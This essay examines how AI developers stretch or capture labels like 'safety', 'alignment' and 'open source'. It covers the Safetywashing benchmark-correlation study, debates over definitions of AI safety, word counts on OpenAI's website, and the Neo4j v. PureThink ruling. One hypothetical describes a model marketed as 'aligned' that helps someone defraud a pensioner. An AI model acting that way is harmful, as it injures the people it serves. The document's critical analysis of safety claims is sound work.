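Claims of safety can't be checked by looking for missing files, as claims of openness can. Developers support them with benchmark scores, but a model may score well because it is better at answering questions in general. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested how much this affects safety scores. If the scores rise whenever models become more capable, a company can train a larger model and present the result as progress on safety.

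They began with 26 chat models and twelve tests of general ability, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They rescaled the results so that every test had the same average and spread. A technique called principal component analysis then found the weighted sum of the twelve results on which the models differed most:

ability score = *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *w*₁₂*z*₁₂

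Here *z*₁ to *z*₁₂ are a model's rescaled results, and *w*₁ to *w*₁₂ are the weights, whose squares must add up to 1. This sum, the first principal component, accounted for 70.8% of the variation among the chat models. A model that did well on one test therefore tended to do well on the rest. Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85 and the tiny Qwen-1.5 0.5B scored −7.56.

Next they ranked the models by ability and by their score on each safety benchmark, with higher scores always meaning safer. Then they measured how closely each safety ranking matched the ability ranking.

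| Model | Ability rank | Safety rank | Difference | Difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Spearman's rank correlation is 1 − 6*S*/(*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *S* is the sum of the squared differences and *n* the number of models. Here it is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. Identical rankings give 1, exactly opposite rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give a value near 0. Ren and colleagues write 0.9 as 90%, but this measures how closely the two rankings agree, not the proportion of models or responses that are safe.

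### Which benchmarks followed ability

Ren and colleagues called a correlation below 40% low. For comparison, they found that pairs of ability tests correlated at 67.5% on average.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding of long texts, used in research on supervising very capable AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
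| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Quality of replies in conversation, graded by a language model | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Which of two replies users prefer | 62.1% |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of groups in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding social stereotypes | 28.5% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to get round a model's refusals | −31.4% |
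| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology part | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Scores on around half of the benchmarks in the study rose closely with models' ability. These included MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, two common measures of alignment. People prefer correct and well-written answers, so a more skilful model wins more votes. Graders also mark down a model for its mistakes even if it is intent-aligned. Their scores therefore reflect both a model's aims and its skill, and a developer that cites them as evidence of alignment may be reporting mostly skill.

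A negative figure means that more capable models did worse. The biology result has a strong negative correlation with capability because a model that knows more biology also knows more dangerous biology. Ren and colleagues still consider such benchmarks hard to misuse, since a developer cannot improve the score just by building a more capable model. Their 40% line identifies scores that a company could raise without working on safety, so a benchmark with a strong negative correlation passes.

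Small differences in a test's design can change the result completely. Some questions in the bias benchmark BBQ leave out the facts needed to answer them, so a model that names a culprit must be relying on a stereotype. Other questions supply the facts, to check reading comprehension. Scores on the incomplete questions had a correlation of −37.3% with ability, while scores on the complete ones had a correlation of 76.8%. Ren and colleagues criticise Google DeepMind for reporting results on the complete questions as a measure of safety.

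Another example is calibration, which means that a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose one model is always 70% confident and is right 70% of the time, while another is always 90% confident and is right 95% of the time. Only the first is perfectly calibrated. The Brier score, where lower is better, adds the squared calibration error to a term that shrinks as a model becomes very accurate. The first model scores 0 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 and the second scores 0.05² + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.05. The second scores much better despite its worse calibration because it is right more often. Across chat models, Brier results followed accuracy at 95.5%, while a measure of calibration error alone followed it at only 20.1%.

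### How far to trust the correlations

The 40% line is a convention, and 26 models is a small sample. By a standard approximation, the 95% range is about 31% to 81% for Chatbot Arena's figure, which includes 40%, and about 57% to 90% for MT-Bench's. The true ranges are wider, because several of the models came from the same families and shared much of their design.

The figures also describe the models of 2024. One benchmark in the study, ANLI, contained questions its creators chose because they fooled the best models of an earlier generation. By 2024, its scores had an 81.5% correlation with general ability. Ren and colleagues concluded that researchers should repeat such checks as training methods change, and they published their code. Anyone who cites MT-Bench's 78.7% for a model released in 2026 assumes that the correlation still holds.

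A benchmark can be useful even if its scores correlate highly with general capability. Ren and colleagues asked whether a better score proves progress in safety research beyond what larger models bring anyway. But a hospital choosing a chatbot benefits if a more capable model repeats fewer medical myths, whether the improvement came from safety research or from more computing power.

The correlation may also be a poor guide to the models a buyer is comparing. In the five-model example, the ability and safety rankings correlate at 0.9 but put B and C in opposite orders, so someone choosing between those two would learn something from the safety benchmark that they could not learn from the ability score. Ren and colleagues included models of very different sizes, which tends to raise correlations. Among a few leading models of similar ability, the same benchmark might be much more informative.

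Researchers can also compare two safety techniques by applying each to a copy of the same model. General ability then differs much less between the copies, so it is less likely to explain a difference in the results. Ren and colleagues accept this, but they think researchers tend not to keep using such controls. In research on how well models handle damaged images, for example, early measures controlled for general ability, but later researchers gradually adopted measures that did not.

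A low correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark is good either, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge. A benchmark that scored models at random would have a correlation near zero and measure nothing. Researchers still have to show that models with better scores cause less harm in use.

*Safety Washing*, a 2026 proposal for a Safety Washing Index, examines that gap between tests and use. It uses "safety washing" to mean the systematic overestimation of safety by current testing methods, whereas Ren and colleagues use the term for presenting gains in ability as gains in safety. Either, both or neither could apply to a given model. The index is a list of criteria for auditing safety claims, based on five ways in which test results can fail to match behaviour. The proposal distinguishes this built-in gap from the ordinary case in which a model receives inputs unlike those in its tests.

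The proposal cites published results as evidence for all five. These results can show that the problems occur, but a buyer would also need to know whether the index predicts anything. Researchers could test this by scoring a group of models, waiting a year, and checking whether those with worse scores had caused more harm than their benchmark results suggested.

### When the audit becomes the target

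Once a check affects sales or funding, developers have a reason to satisfy it with as little effort as possible. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse called their own explanation of scoring methods "a manual for lobbyists" as well as a defence against them. They predicted that companies would press regulators to give most weight to the features that are easiest to provide. If safety benchmarks were required to have a low correlation with ability, researchers could use similar tactics, such as choosing a noisy test or a convenient set of models.

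Researchers argued over this problem in 2022, when Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika, who later worked on the correlation study, introduced X-Risk Sheets. These are questionnaires for papers that claim to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. Researchers must explain how their work would reduce that risk and give evidence that it does more than make AI more capable.

Critics expected researchers to treat the sheets as a formality. One compared them with the safety forms psychology students complete before an experiment, saying that most students decide what they want to do and then slant their answers to fit. The sheet attached to a paper on forecasting said that better forecasts could help political leaders cope with the turbulence AI might cause. A critic who had spent about two years building a forecasting platform, and left because the work no longer seemed important for alignment,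 replied that almost any AI paper could be justified in such general terms. The critic feared that the sheets would increase safetywashing by pushing researchers with nothing to say about safety to say something.

A colleague of Hendrycks agreed that people would exploit the questionnaire, but thought they could exploit vague claims and personal influence much more easily. Without the questionnaire, researchers can describe a paper differently to a funder and a colleague. By filling it in, they commit to one written account, and the standard questions let critics challenge specific answers. Researchers whose work mainly makes AI more capable must either admit it or write down an argument that others can refute.

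The forecasting paper supports both sides. Its sheet was as general as the critics said, but they could quote it and explain what was wrong with it, which they could not have done with a private assurance to a funder. The defender also wanted to limit the sheets to papers presented as safety work or used to seek safety funding, which would address much of the worry about researchers with nothing to say. The method still depends on reviewers and funders challenging the answers, and the defender conceded that no questionnaire would help if they only checked that it was filled in.

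## Telling stretching, honest dispute and capture apart

An audit can show whether a product meets a standard, but someone has to choose the standard first. When people start to use "safe" in a new way, they may be stretching the word to cover a new danger, openly disputing what it should mean, or letting the companies that profit from it decide, which is capture. Readers can deal with stretching by asking what the word now covers, and with a dispute by weighing the reasons. Neither is enough against capture, because a company can ignore a good argument and keep using the word as it likes.

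### How "safety" came to cover more

In 2016 the psychologist Nick Haslam introduced the term "concept creep" for the gradual widening of the meaning of words about harm. In the 1970s, for example, researchers used "bullying" to mean children deliberately and repeatedly attacking somebody weaker. The meaning later spread horizontally, to new kinds of behaviour such as shunning a colleague or threatening somebody online, and vertically, to milder cases such as a single act or one not meant to hurt. Researchers later applied the idea to words for protection from harm, including "safety".

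Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, argue that the meaning of "safety" has crept in both directions since people began applying it to AI. They start from safety engineering, where harm means damage to human health, property or the environment. Engineers traditionally worried most about death, injury and severe psychological damage such as trauma.

The horizontal creep extended "safety" to cover injustice and human extinction. A discussion paper for the 2023 AI Safety Summit, a meeting of governments and companies in Britain, listed bias and disruption to labour markets among the harms to assess. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, wanted a definition of safety that included poor working conditions in the AI industry. The vertical creep extended the term to anxiety, loneliness and compulsive use. Some researchers now want safety tests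 for chatbots to measure the effect on users' "emotional wellbeing".

Fearnley and Habli think the technology caused much of this. A nuclear power station's control system follows fixed rules inside known boundaries. A chatbot holds open-ended conversations with huge numbers of people, some of whom are already ill, so it can do kinds of harm that engineers rarely had to consider.

That explanation works better for loneliness than for extinction. Fearnley and Habli mostly compare the engineers' use of "safety" with later uses in AI, and do not measure how one group's usage changed. David Krueger recalls that people who feared extinction were already adopting "AI safety" in about 2015, so the term's meaning within AI did not have to expand much. Killing everyone is also a harm to human health. The new part is the fear that humanity could survive but lose control of its future, which Fearnley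 and Habli also count under extinction risk.

They do not say whether the wider meaning is better on balance, but they see two benefits. People who assess a system consider more ways it could hurt people, and how those harms might combine. Assessors also have to say which harm they mean, because the word alone no longer makes it clear. Engineers can do this in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use and setting. Britain's nuclear industry developed the method more than sixty years ago. In a safety case for a chatbot, the developer could list depression among users as a risk and explain how far it has reduced that risk, and for whom.

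The main harm is that researchers have split into factions. The philosopher John Tasioulas complained that the summit's declaration stretched safety to "pretty much all values under the sun". Reed Albergotti, a technology journalist, compared this to making the US workplace safety agency also responsible for preventing discrimination. Other researchers dislike including extinction because they do not want to be associated with longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in today's decisions.

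When "safe" covers more kinds of harm, people say which kinds they mean only if someone insists. A hospital can ask a supplier which harms it has tested for, but a company can advertise its product as "safer" without naming any. Totals are especially easy to misread when they include mild harms. Suppose users report 1,000 safety failures in a month, of which 980 are upsetting replies and 20 are replies that encouraged self-harm. If the developer prevents 900 of the upsetting replies but none of those encouraging self-harm, it can truthfully announce that safety failures have fallen by 90%. Reporting the two kinds separately would prevent this misreading and keep the wider meaning.

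### Should "AI safety" cover every harm from AI?

In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) openly defend the wide meaning of "AI safety". They propose that a research project belongs to the field if, and only if, it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI systems. They think many researchers would agree if asked but behave as though the field were narrower. Some treat it as the study of catastrophes that future systems might cause, and others as a branch of safety engineering, which leaves out work that doesn't use engineering methods.

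Harding and Kirk-Giannini judge each definition by whether it explains what the field's recognised projects have in common and whether adopting it would help reduce harm. On the first point, they note that most technical work studies existing models and applies to small harms as well as large ones. A language model can produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because its training text contained such things. Limiting the field to catastrophes would exclude much of what its members do, and requiring engineering methods would exclude philosophical work on whether an intelligent machine would have reason to seek power.

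On the second point, they imagine three research communities. The first ranks projects only by how much harm they can be expected to prevent. The second considers only projects about future catastrophes, and the third only projects that use engineering methods. They expect the first to prevent the most harm, because the other two reject some useful projects in advance.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini reach this conclusion too easily, because they simply assume that the community with the broad definition ranks projects by merit. Real funders may not. Harding and Kirk-Giannini acknowledge that research on existing systems is easier to do and to assess, so funders who like measurable results could neglect future dangers even if those mattered more. They reply to a similar worry that research on catastrophes would keep its priority if it deserved to, and add that they suspect it doesn't. That would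 hardly reassure someone who thinks extinction is likely.

Some people with that fear want a separate term. In a 2022 discussion among alignment researchers, one participant urged the others to say "existential safety" or "x-safety" more often. A developer might get away with calling a chatbot "safer" because it is more polite, but politeness wouldn't support a claim of existential safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini oppose any separate discipline for catastrophic risk because they think researchers on large and small harms can learn a lot from each other. But people can name one kind of harm without founding a discipline, so both sides could use "AI safety" for the field and "existential safety" for one of its problems.

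Their definition also describes a field of research rather than a product. A project belongs to AI safety if it aims to reduce harm, even if it fails, but somebody buying a "safe" model needs the work to have succeeded. A company can therefore employ hundreds of people who do AI safety research by this definition and still sell a dangerous model.

### The engineers' complaint

Other critics object less to how many harms "safety" now covers than to the evidence that developers offer for it. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) make this objection in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, a paper for the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation critical of the AI industry. They explain that in defence and other fields where failures kill people, somebody has to decide how much risk is tolerable before engineers can judge a system.

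They trace this approach to Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project. Starr proposed that the risk from nuclear power should never exceed the risks people normally accept in daily life, which he put at about 100 deaths a year per million people. He also thought that experts in a democracy should measure risks and let society decide which to accept.

Engineers turn such limits into requirements for equipment. One widely used scale has four levels, each setting how often a safety device may fail when it is needed.

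| Safety integrity level | Chance of failure when needed | Factor by which the device reduces risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% to 10% | 10 to 100 |
| 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 100 to 1,000 |
| 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 10,000 to 100,000 |

Suppose the pressure in a boiler would become dangerous once every ten years. A shut-off valve that fails one time in 500 meets level 2 and reduces explosions to one every 5,000 years. The safety case presents evidence that the valve is that reliable.

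Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI developers have kept the engineers' vocabulary but abandoned their order of work, in which a target is set first and a safety case then shows that the system meets it. Google DeepMind's framework for dangerous capabilities instead uses a safety case to help set the target. Under other proposals, developers would argue that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe", without specifying how large a catastrophe counts or how unlikely it must be. "Red-teaming" in computer security means staging an attack to test whether an organisation can detect and respond to intruders, but in AI it has come to mean probing a model for harmful answers. A military official who reads that a model has a safety case may assume that it meets the older, stricter standard.

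Khlaaf and Myers West call this "safety revisionism" and think it has made safety easier to dismiss. They quote the US vice president, JD Vance, as saying that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety" but by building things such as reliable power plants, though power plants are reliable in large part because of safety engineering. One speech is weak evidence that AI developers changed what politicians mean by "safety", since a politician who says this may simply dislike regulation.

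In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Dobbe (2025) makes a related complaint about the International AI Safety Report, which 96 experts wrote for governments. Dobbe argues that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron because safety belongs to a whole system, including its operators and the organisation that runs it, and never to a model alone. Dobbe's version of safety engineering also covers management, law and public attitudes, so it is much less narrowly technical than the version Harding and Kirk-Giannini rejected.

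Developers can fairly reply that Starr's method needs failure rates, which engineers can measure for a valve but not for an AI catastrophe. Testing what a model can do is a reasonable start, and Khlaaf and Myers West accept that such tests can be useful if they are systematic. But they are right that developers should not describe the tests in terms that imply more than the tests show.

The philosophers are discussing which harms count and the engineers are discussing what evidence a claim requires, so they disagree less than they seem to. Someone could want "safe" to cover depression and unfair loan decisions as well as explosions, and also want a stated limit for each. Khlaaf and Myers West make a more serious charge, that of capture, when they say that developers are deciding for themselves how much risk the public should tolerate.

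### "Alignment" in two senses at once

A company can benefit from a word's popular meaning without committing itself to that meaning. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni, 2026) explains this through polysemy, which means that one word has several related senses. Polysemy is usually harmless, as when "school" means either a building or the people in it. It becomes strategic when different listeners take a word in different senses and the speaker can deny having meant one of them.

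LaCroix and colleagues call one form of this "glosslighting", a blend of "glossary" and "gaslight". The speaker uses a word with a technical definition, lets the audience assume the familiar, more impressive meaning, and can fall back on the technical one if challenged.

"Alignment" is one of their examples. To the public, it suggests that an AI system is in moral harmony with human values. Developers usually measure something narrower, such as how well a model has learned which answers people prefer. Suppose a company announces that its model is "aligned with human values" because test users preferred its answers 70% of the time. When the model later helps somebody defraud a pensioner, the company says that "aligned" referred only to the preference test. In Stevenson's persuasive definition, a speaker replaces a word's old description with a new one, but here the company keeps both, using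 the broad meaning to win customers and the narrow one to limit what it must answer for.

LaCroix and colleagues say that glosslighting need not be deliberate. A researcher may use a term sincerely, a journalist may copy it, and investors may reward the company that sounds most impressive. They still hold people responsible for continuing to use a word when those people can foresee that it will mislead outsiders, and they don't accept quotation marks or a footnote as an excuse. For a general audience, they would replace "alignment" with a literal description, such as how closely a model's output matches the preferences of its developer or users. They suggest that "software bug or design defect" would sometimes do.

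Their definition ignores intentions, so it works well for finding misleading words but poorly for finding captured ones. Staff at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute liked "alignment" because it had little meaning of its own, which is nearly the opposite of exploiting a familiar meaning. Paul Christiano also used the word narrowly, but he explained what he meant and later added "intent" to mark the difference. The word "bug" also leaves something out, because a model can run exactly as designed and still pursue an aim its developer never chose. Readers have better grounds for suspicion when a narrow definition appears only after somebody has complained.

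### Ethics-washing and safetywashing

Critics often accuse companies of "washing" when they suspect capture. The term is modelled on "greenwashing", which Jay Westerveld coined after noticing that hotels asked guests to reuse their towels for the sake of the environment while saving on laundry. "Ethics-washing" was in use by 2018, when the technology policy scholar Ben Wagner put it in the title of an essay about companies that offered ethics as an alternative to regulation. In March 2019 Google announced an outside council to advise it on AI ethics, then dissolved it nine days later after people inside and outside the company objected to some of its members. Many commentators called the episode ethics-washing.

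The origin of "safetywashing" is less certain. One person who worked in AI ethics remembers hearing it often in 2018. It spread among alignment researchers after 2022, when an essayist who had not come across it before proposed it as a parallel to greenwashing. The essay's main example from AI was a new company that planned to train models to use every software interface and called this the "safest path to general intelligence". The essayist guessed that the project would do more harm than good, but admitted to knowing only what was on the company's website.

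*Beware safety-washing* (Vaintrob, 2023) defines safety-washing as misleading people into thinking that a product is safe, or that safety is a high priority for a company, when it is not. For example, a company might choose whichever approach to safety is most convenient, or publicise its safety team without giving it much power. Vaintrob says this confuses the public about what matters, leads people to take jobs at companies whose work they would otherwise avoid, and makes everyone feel safer than they should. It also gives companies less reason to improve, because they already get credit for safety.

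Vaintrob's example of safety-washing was a company that talks about safety when it means that its model is unbiased and not hateful. One reader thought that preventing bias was relevant to safety, and objected that nobody knows the correct approach to AI safety. Outsiders can measure a company's carbon emissions or see how it treats animals, the reader argued, but they can't easily show that it is "doing it wrong" on AI. The reader feared that people would use the charge of safety-washing as a "bludgeon" against anyone who preferred a different approach.

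Vaintrob did not want to create another term for attacking people, but questioned whether people really know the right approach to the climate or to humane farming. Vaintrob also distinguished several reasons a developer might work on reducing sexist output. One may see it as practice for controlling more dangerous systems, or may think that sexism matters in itself. Another may find the harder safety problems too difficult, and work on sexism because it is easier and the public will still call it safety. The reader, describing their own position, added the case of someone who has studied the arguments about extinction, found them weak, and decided to work on harms from existing systems. That person is honestly trying to make AI safer but could easily be accused of safety-washing.

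These developers look alike from the outside, so a charge of washing that depends on their motives is very hard to prove. It is easier to compare what a company promised with what it did. If a company says it never releases a model before its safety team has finished testing, and then releases one early, it has misled people under any definition of safety. The reader's objection applies to honest disagreement about methods, but not to broken promises.

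A company can use either a broad or a narrow definition of safety to draw attention away from other risks, so the breadth of its definition is not evidence of washing. Vaintrob worried that talk about bias could distract from extinction, while an essay in Public Seminar (2024) called longtermism a form of ethics-washing because it draws attention away from present injustice. Harding and Kirk-Giannini warn that if safety means only preventing future catastrophes, developers can talk about it while resisting effective regulation.

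Washing does not always involve a lie. One person who left a well-paid job to work on AI policy in the European Parliament later admitted to looking for something that resembled a contribution to AI safety, with only a tenuous idea of how it would help. Critics can deceive themselves too. In *Ethics-washing and Us-washing*, Harcourt (2026) warns that attacking AI can become a way of avoiding our own responsibility for the values and behaviour these systems embody.

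### What OpenAI's word counts can show

In *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026) counted words in 424 articles that OpenAI published on its website between December 2015 and July 2025. They counted related forms of a word together, so "safe" includes "safety" and "safely".

| Word | 2016 | 2019 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 (to July) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| safe | 13 | 121 | 64 | 384 | 687 | 322 |
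| risk | 2 | 19 | 45 | 203 | 386 | 199 |
| responsible | 3 | 8 | 5 | 50 | 28 | 37 |
| alignment | 0 | 5 | 57 | 37 | 40 | 18 |
| ethics | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 3 |

"Safe" appeared 53 times as often on OpenAI's website in 2024 as in 2016, but OpenAI was also publishing much more by then. Wilfley and colleagues give no yearly totals of articles or words. If OpenAI had published 53 times as much text in 2024 as in 2016, "safe" would have made up the same share of the words in both years.

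Comparing two words within the same year avoids this problem. In 2022 OpenAI used "alignment" almost as often as "safe", but by 2024 it used "alignment" only once for every 17 uses of "safe". Growth in output can't explain that drop, but a change of subject might, for instance if more of the articles announced products and fewer described research.

The same comparison doesn't support one of the study's main conclusions. Wilfley and colleagues write that OpenAI absorbed ethics into a vocabulary of safety and alignment and increasingly omits the language of ethics. But the word "ethics" never appeared in the website's articles from 2015 to 2018, and its highest count, seven, came in 2024, so OpenAI had no earlier ethical vocabulary there to abandon.

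Word counts also combine a word's different meanings, so a count can stay fairly steady while the word's main meaning changes. "Policy" appeared 143 times in 2017 and 122 times in 2024. In 2017 it mostly meant the rule by which a program chooses its next action, a technical term in machine learning, but by 2024 it often referred to rules for users or to government.

When Wilfley and colleagues read the articles, they found that only 16 of the 424 mentioned ethics, and 11 of those did so only once. The article with the most mentions announced a new chief compliance officer, and the word was part of his previous job title at Uber. OpenAI had tagged 52 research articles "Ethics & Safety", but only seven of them used "ethics" in the text. The word was more common in research publications, appearing in 31 of 180. Wilfley and colleagues suggest that academic co-authors encouraged this, though research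 papers are also longer and so more likely to contain any given word.

They conclude that OpenAI engaged in significant ethics-washing. Their counts can't establish that, because ethics-washing is a gap between what a company says and what it does, and they measured only what OpenAI said. OpenAI is also a strange example of ethics-washing because it hardly ever mentions ethics, though it could still mislead people with "safe" or "responsible". The counts do show that OpenAI much preferred to talk about safety. To find out whether it used that word honestly, someone would have to compare particular claims with the products they described.

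### Who gains, and who is bound

A reader who meets a new use of a label can start by asking who gains from it, for example by listing the products that qualify only under the new meaning and checking who sells them. When MiniMax called M2.7 open source, its own model qualified under the new meaning. A gain is a reason to look more closely, but it doesn't prove bad faith, because almost everyone in these disputes has something to gain. Bias researchers would have a better claim to safety funding if Harding and Kirk-Giannini prevailed, and safety engineers would have more authority if Khlaaf and Myers West did.

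A more revealing test is whether the speaker has stated the new meaning, and when. Harding and Kirk-Giannini state theirs in one sentence that anyone can quote against them, and they say what it excludes, such as research on how AI could help people to flourish. This makes the stretched word open to dispute, because opponents know what they are opposing. The company that called its model "aligned with human values" gave its definition only after the fraud, so nobody could dispute it in time. A definition in a technical appendix is not much better if customers see only the advertisement.

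A company can define a label clearly without being bound by the definition. To check whether it is bound, a reader can look for one of the company's own products that would fail the definition, and ask what the company would then have to do, who decides that a product has failed, and whether the company can loosen the definition afterwards. For example, a developer might publish a precise limit on dangerous answers, test its own models against it, and raise the limit whenever a model exceeds it. The limit is clear, but it doesn't restrict the developer. The developer has captured the label if customers and regulators accept its verdicts.

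The Fair Trade movement, which certifies goods bought from poorer producers on better terms, suggests how capture can happen gradually. A researcher who studied the movement told Vaintrob that major companies' involvement seemed to have weakened its standards and led to more weak certification schemes. The researcher guessed that completely excluding AI companies from safety decisions would be counterproductive, but thought that others should limit their influence and watch it closely.

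Suppose a chatbot company expands its definition of "safe" to cover emotional harm. It might announce the change, set a limit on how often the chatbot may encourage self-harm, and agree to withdraw any version that independent clinicians find to be over the limit. People could still argue that the limit is too high or that emotional harm belongs under another word, and the company would have to answer them. If the company instead mentions emotional harm only in months when its score improves, critics have no consistent position to argue with.

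## Acting against false use: courts, regulators and peers

When a company keeps using a label its product does not qualify for, a competitor can sue, a regulator can act against the company, or other developers can correct it in public. The best-known American ruling on the term "open source" came from a lawsuit between a database company and a former business partner.

### Neo4j v. PureThink

Neo4j sells software for managing databases of connected records. It first offered its Enterprise Edition either under a paid licence or free of charge under the GNU Affero General Public License version 3 (AGPL), an OSI-approved copyleft licence. For version 3.4, released in May 2018, Neo4j kept the text of the AGPL and added the Commons Clause, which forbids users from selling the software or certain services based on it. Six months later, it released version 3.5 under a paid licence only.

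John Mark Suhy's company PureThink had sold Neo4j's software to US government agencies. After PureThink's partnership with Neo4j ended, Suhy helped found an organisation that took version 3.4 of the software, deleted the Commons Clause from the licence file and released it under the plain AGPL as ONgDB. Its promoters called it "100% open source". Users downloaded it more than 14,000 times in nearly two years, according to a law professor's summary of the case, *TM infringement and false advertising claims related to putative open source software*. Neo4j sued Suhy and his companies for trademark infringement and false advertising.

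Suhy relied on Section 7 of the AGPL, which says that if a program comes under the AGPL with a further restriction, "you may remove that term". In May 2021 the trial court decided that this did not apply to restrictions added by the software's owner. The AGPL calls each licensee "you", so the court read its ban on further restrictions as binding the people who receive the software, while the owner could license it on any terms. Suhy therefore had no right to remove the Commons Clause, and the court found that calling ONgDB "free and open source" was false. It ordered the defendants to stop making the claim while the case continued.

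In *Neo4j, Inc. v. Purethink, LLC* (2022), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit upheld that order in four pages. The judges called the claim "literally false". Their only reason was that Section 7 lets a user remove only restrictions that an earlier user had added. The ruling is unpublished, so it sets no precedent. The judges also asked only whether the trial judge had abused his discretion, a lenient test.

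### What the court decided about "open source"

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) welcomed the ruling in *Court affirms it's false advertising to claim software is Open Source when it's not*, saying the court had confirmed that "open source" is "a term of art" for software under a particular type of licence and that OSI approval is critically important to users. Bruce Perens told The Register that the case was interesting because "the court enforced the 'Open Source' term", which the OSI had failed to register as a trademark.

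Mitchell replied in *The Open Source Initiative Did Not Win Neo4j v. PureThink* that neither court had mentioned the OSI, its approval or its list of licences. The two sides had agreed that the truth of the advertising depended on whether Suhy could remove the Commons Clause, so the judges answered only that question. The trial court even wrote that Neo4j had released version 3.4, with the Commons Clause attached, under "an open source license". Mitchell thought the judge was repeating the parties' description of the facts and had no interest in what the term means in general, so he did not treat the phrase as a ruling that the licence was open source.

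Mitchell is right about what the courts decided, but he passes over the fact that the advertising was false only if the Commons Clause stopped software from being free and open source. Otherwise, ONgDB would have been free and open source whether or not Suhy could remove the clause. Kühn (2022), in *An Erroneous Preliminary Injunction Granted in Neo4j v. PureThink*, reports that Neo4j admitted that its combined licence was not open source, and the OSI says neither side disputed that the clause makes a licence non-free. The court therefore reached a result that fits the OSI's definition without examining the definition. A defendant who rejected the definition could still ask a judge to decide whether the clause disqualifies software.

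The OSI also had little basis for saying the case showed that its approval matters to users. A false advertisement is unlawful only if the falsehood is likely to affect buyers' decisions. The trial court found that this falsehood was likely to do so because ONgDB was free of charge and Neo4j's edition was not. The court therefore relied on "free" in the sense of price, a reading Stallman had been trying to correct since the 1980s.

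The case helps anyone who wants to sue over the phrase "free and open source", because both courts treated it as a statement of fact that could be false. But Neo4j sued under the Lanham Act, a federal law that allows suits only by businesses whose sales or reputation are harmed. The OSI does not sell software, so it probably could not have brought this case. Neo4j brought it to protect a paid product, after adding a ban on resale to a licence written to allow resale.

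### The dispute over Section 7

Many people who work with copyleft licences think the trial court misread the AGPL. Kühn, who helped to draft it for its publisher, the Free Software Foundation, recalls that the drafters wrote the sentence in Section 7 to address owners who added their own restrictions. Some companies had released software under an older GNU licence with an extra line forbidding commercial use. Businesses recognised the licence, overlooked the extra line and then had to pay for a different licence. The foundation expressed concern about "program authors" who add such terms in its published drafting notes, which supports Kühn's account.

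Neo4j could have avoided the problem by giving its licence a different name and leaving out the preamble. The foundation lets anyone reuse its licence terms on those conditions, but Neo4j used the whole text, including the name. The Open Source Initiative's *User beware* called such combinations a "subterfuge" to "open wash" software, in the hope that nobody reads the addition. So the OSI praised the court for stopping a false use of "open source" but criticised its reasons for finding the use false.

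The case continued after the appeal ruling. The Software Freedom Conservancy, the charity where Kühn works, submitted an expert report from him and complained that earlier news had led many people to think the right to remove the clause was settled. In October 2023 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California excluded the report and decided further claims in Neo4j's favour (*Neo4j, Inc. v. PureThink, LLC et al*, 2023). In July 2024 the court awarded Neo4j $597,000 in damages.

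Suhy appealed (case 24-5538). The Software Freedom Conservancy's *SFC Files Amicus Brief in Support of Users' Rights under AGPLv3§7* (2025) explained that the same wording appears in other GNU licences, so the outcome could affect far more software than Neo4j's. In its brief, the Software Freedom Conservancy (2025) argued that the 2022 ruling did not bind the appeal judges. The Free Software Foundation (2025) filed its own brief in March to correct what it called misstatements by Neo4j about the foundation and its licence. The appeal concerned what owners may add to a copyleft licence. The judges did not have to define "open source", because both sides still accepted that the Commons Clause is a restriction free software cannot have.

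### Why "responsible" is hard to sue over

American courts dismiss legal claims over puffery, which is praise so vague or exaggerated that no reasonable buyer would rely on it. The Ninth Circuit's ruling on Neo4j cites a 1997 case about grass seed, *Southland Sod Farms v. Stover Seed*. The seller had advertised its slow-growing grass with the slogan "Less is More" and the claim "50% Less Mowing". The slogan was puffery, but a competitor could sue over the 50% figure because it is possible to measure how often a lawn needs mowing.

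Fenwick's *Interoperable or Infringing*, a law firm's summary of a December 2024 ruling, describes how the same court treated claims about computer security. Rimini Street competes with Oracle to maintain Oracle's business software. The court held that Oracle could not sue over Rimini's claims to be "more secure", because there was no objective measure to compare them with. It let Oracle sue over "holistic security", which describes a kind of protection that a company either provides or doesn't.

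"Responsible" is even vaguer than "more secure". In 2017 the Ninth Circuit rejected a lawsuit by shareholders of Hewlett-Packard, whose chief executive had resigned after breaking the company's published standards of conduct. The court called a code of ethics "inherently aspirational", meaning that publishing one is not a promise that everyone will follow it. A company could defend a page of responsible AI principles in the same way.

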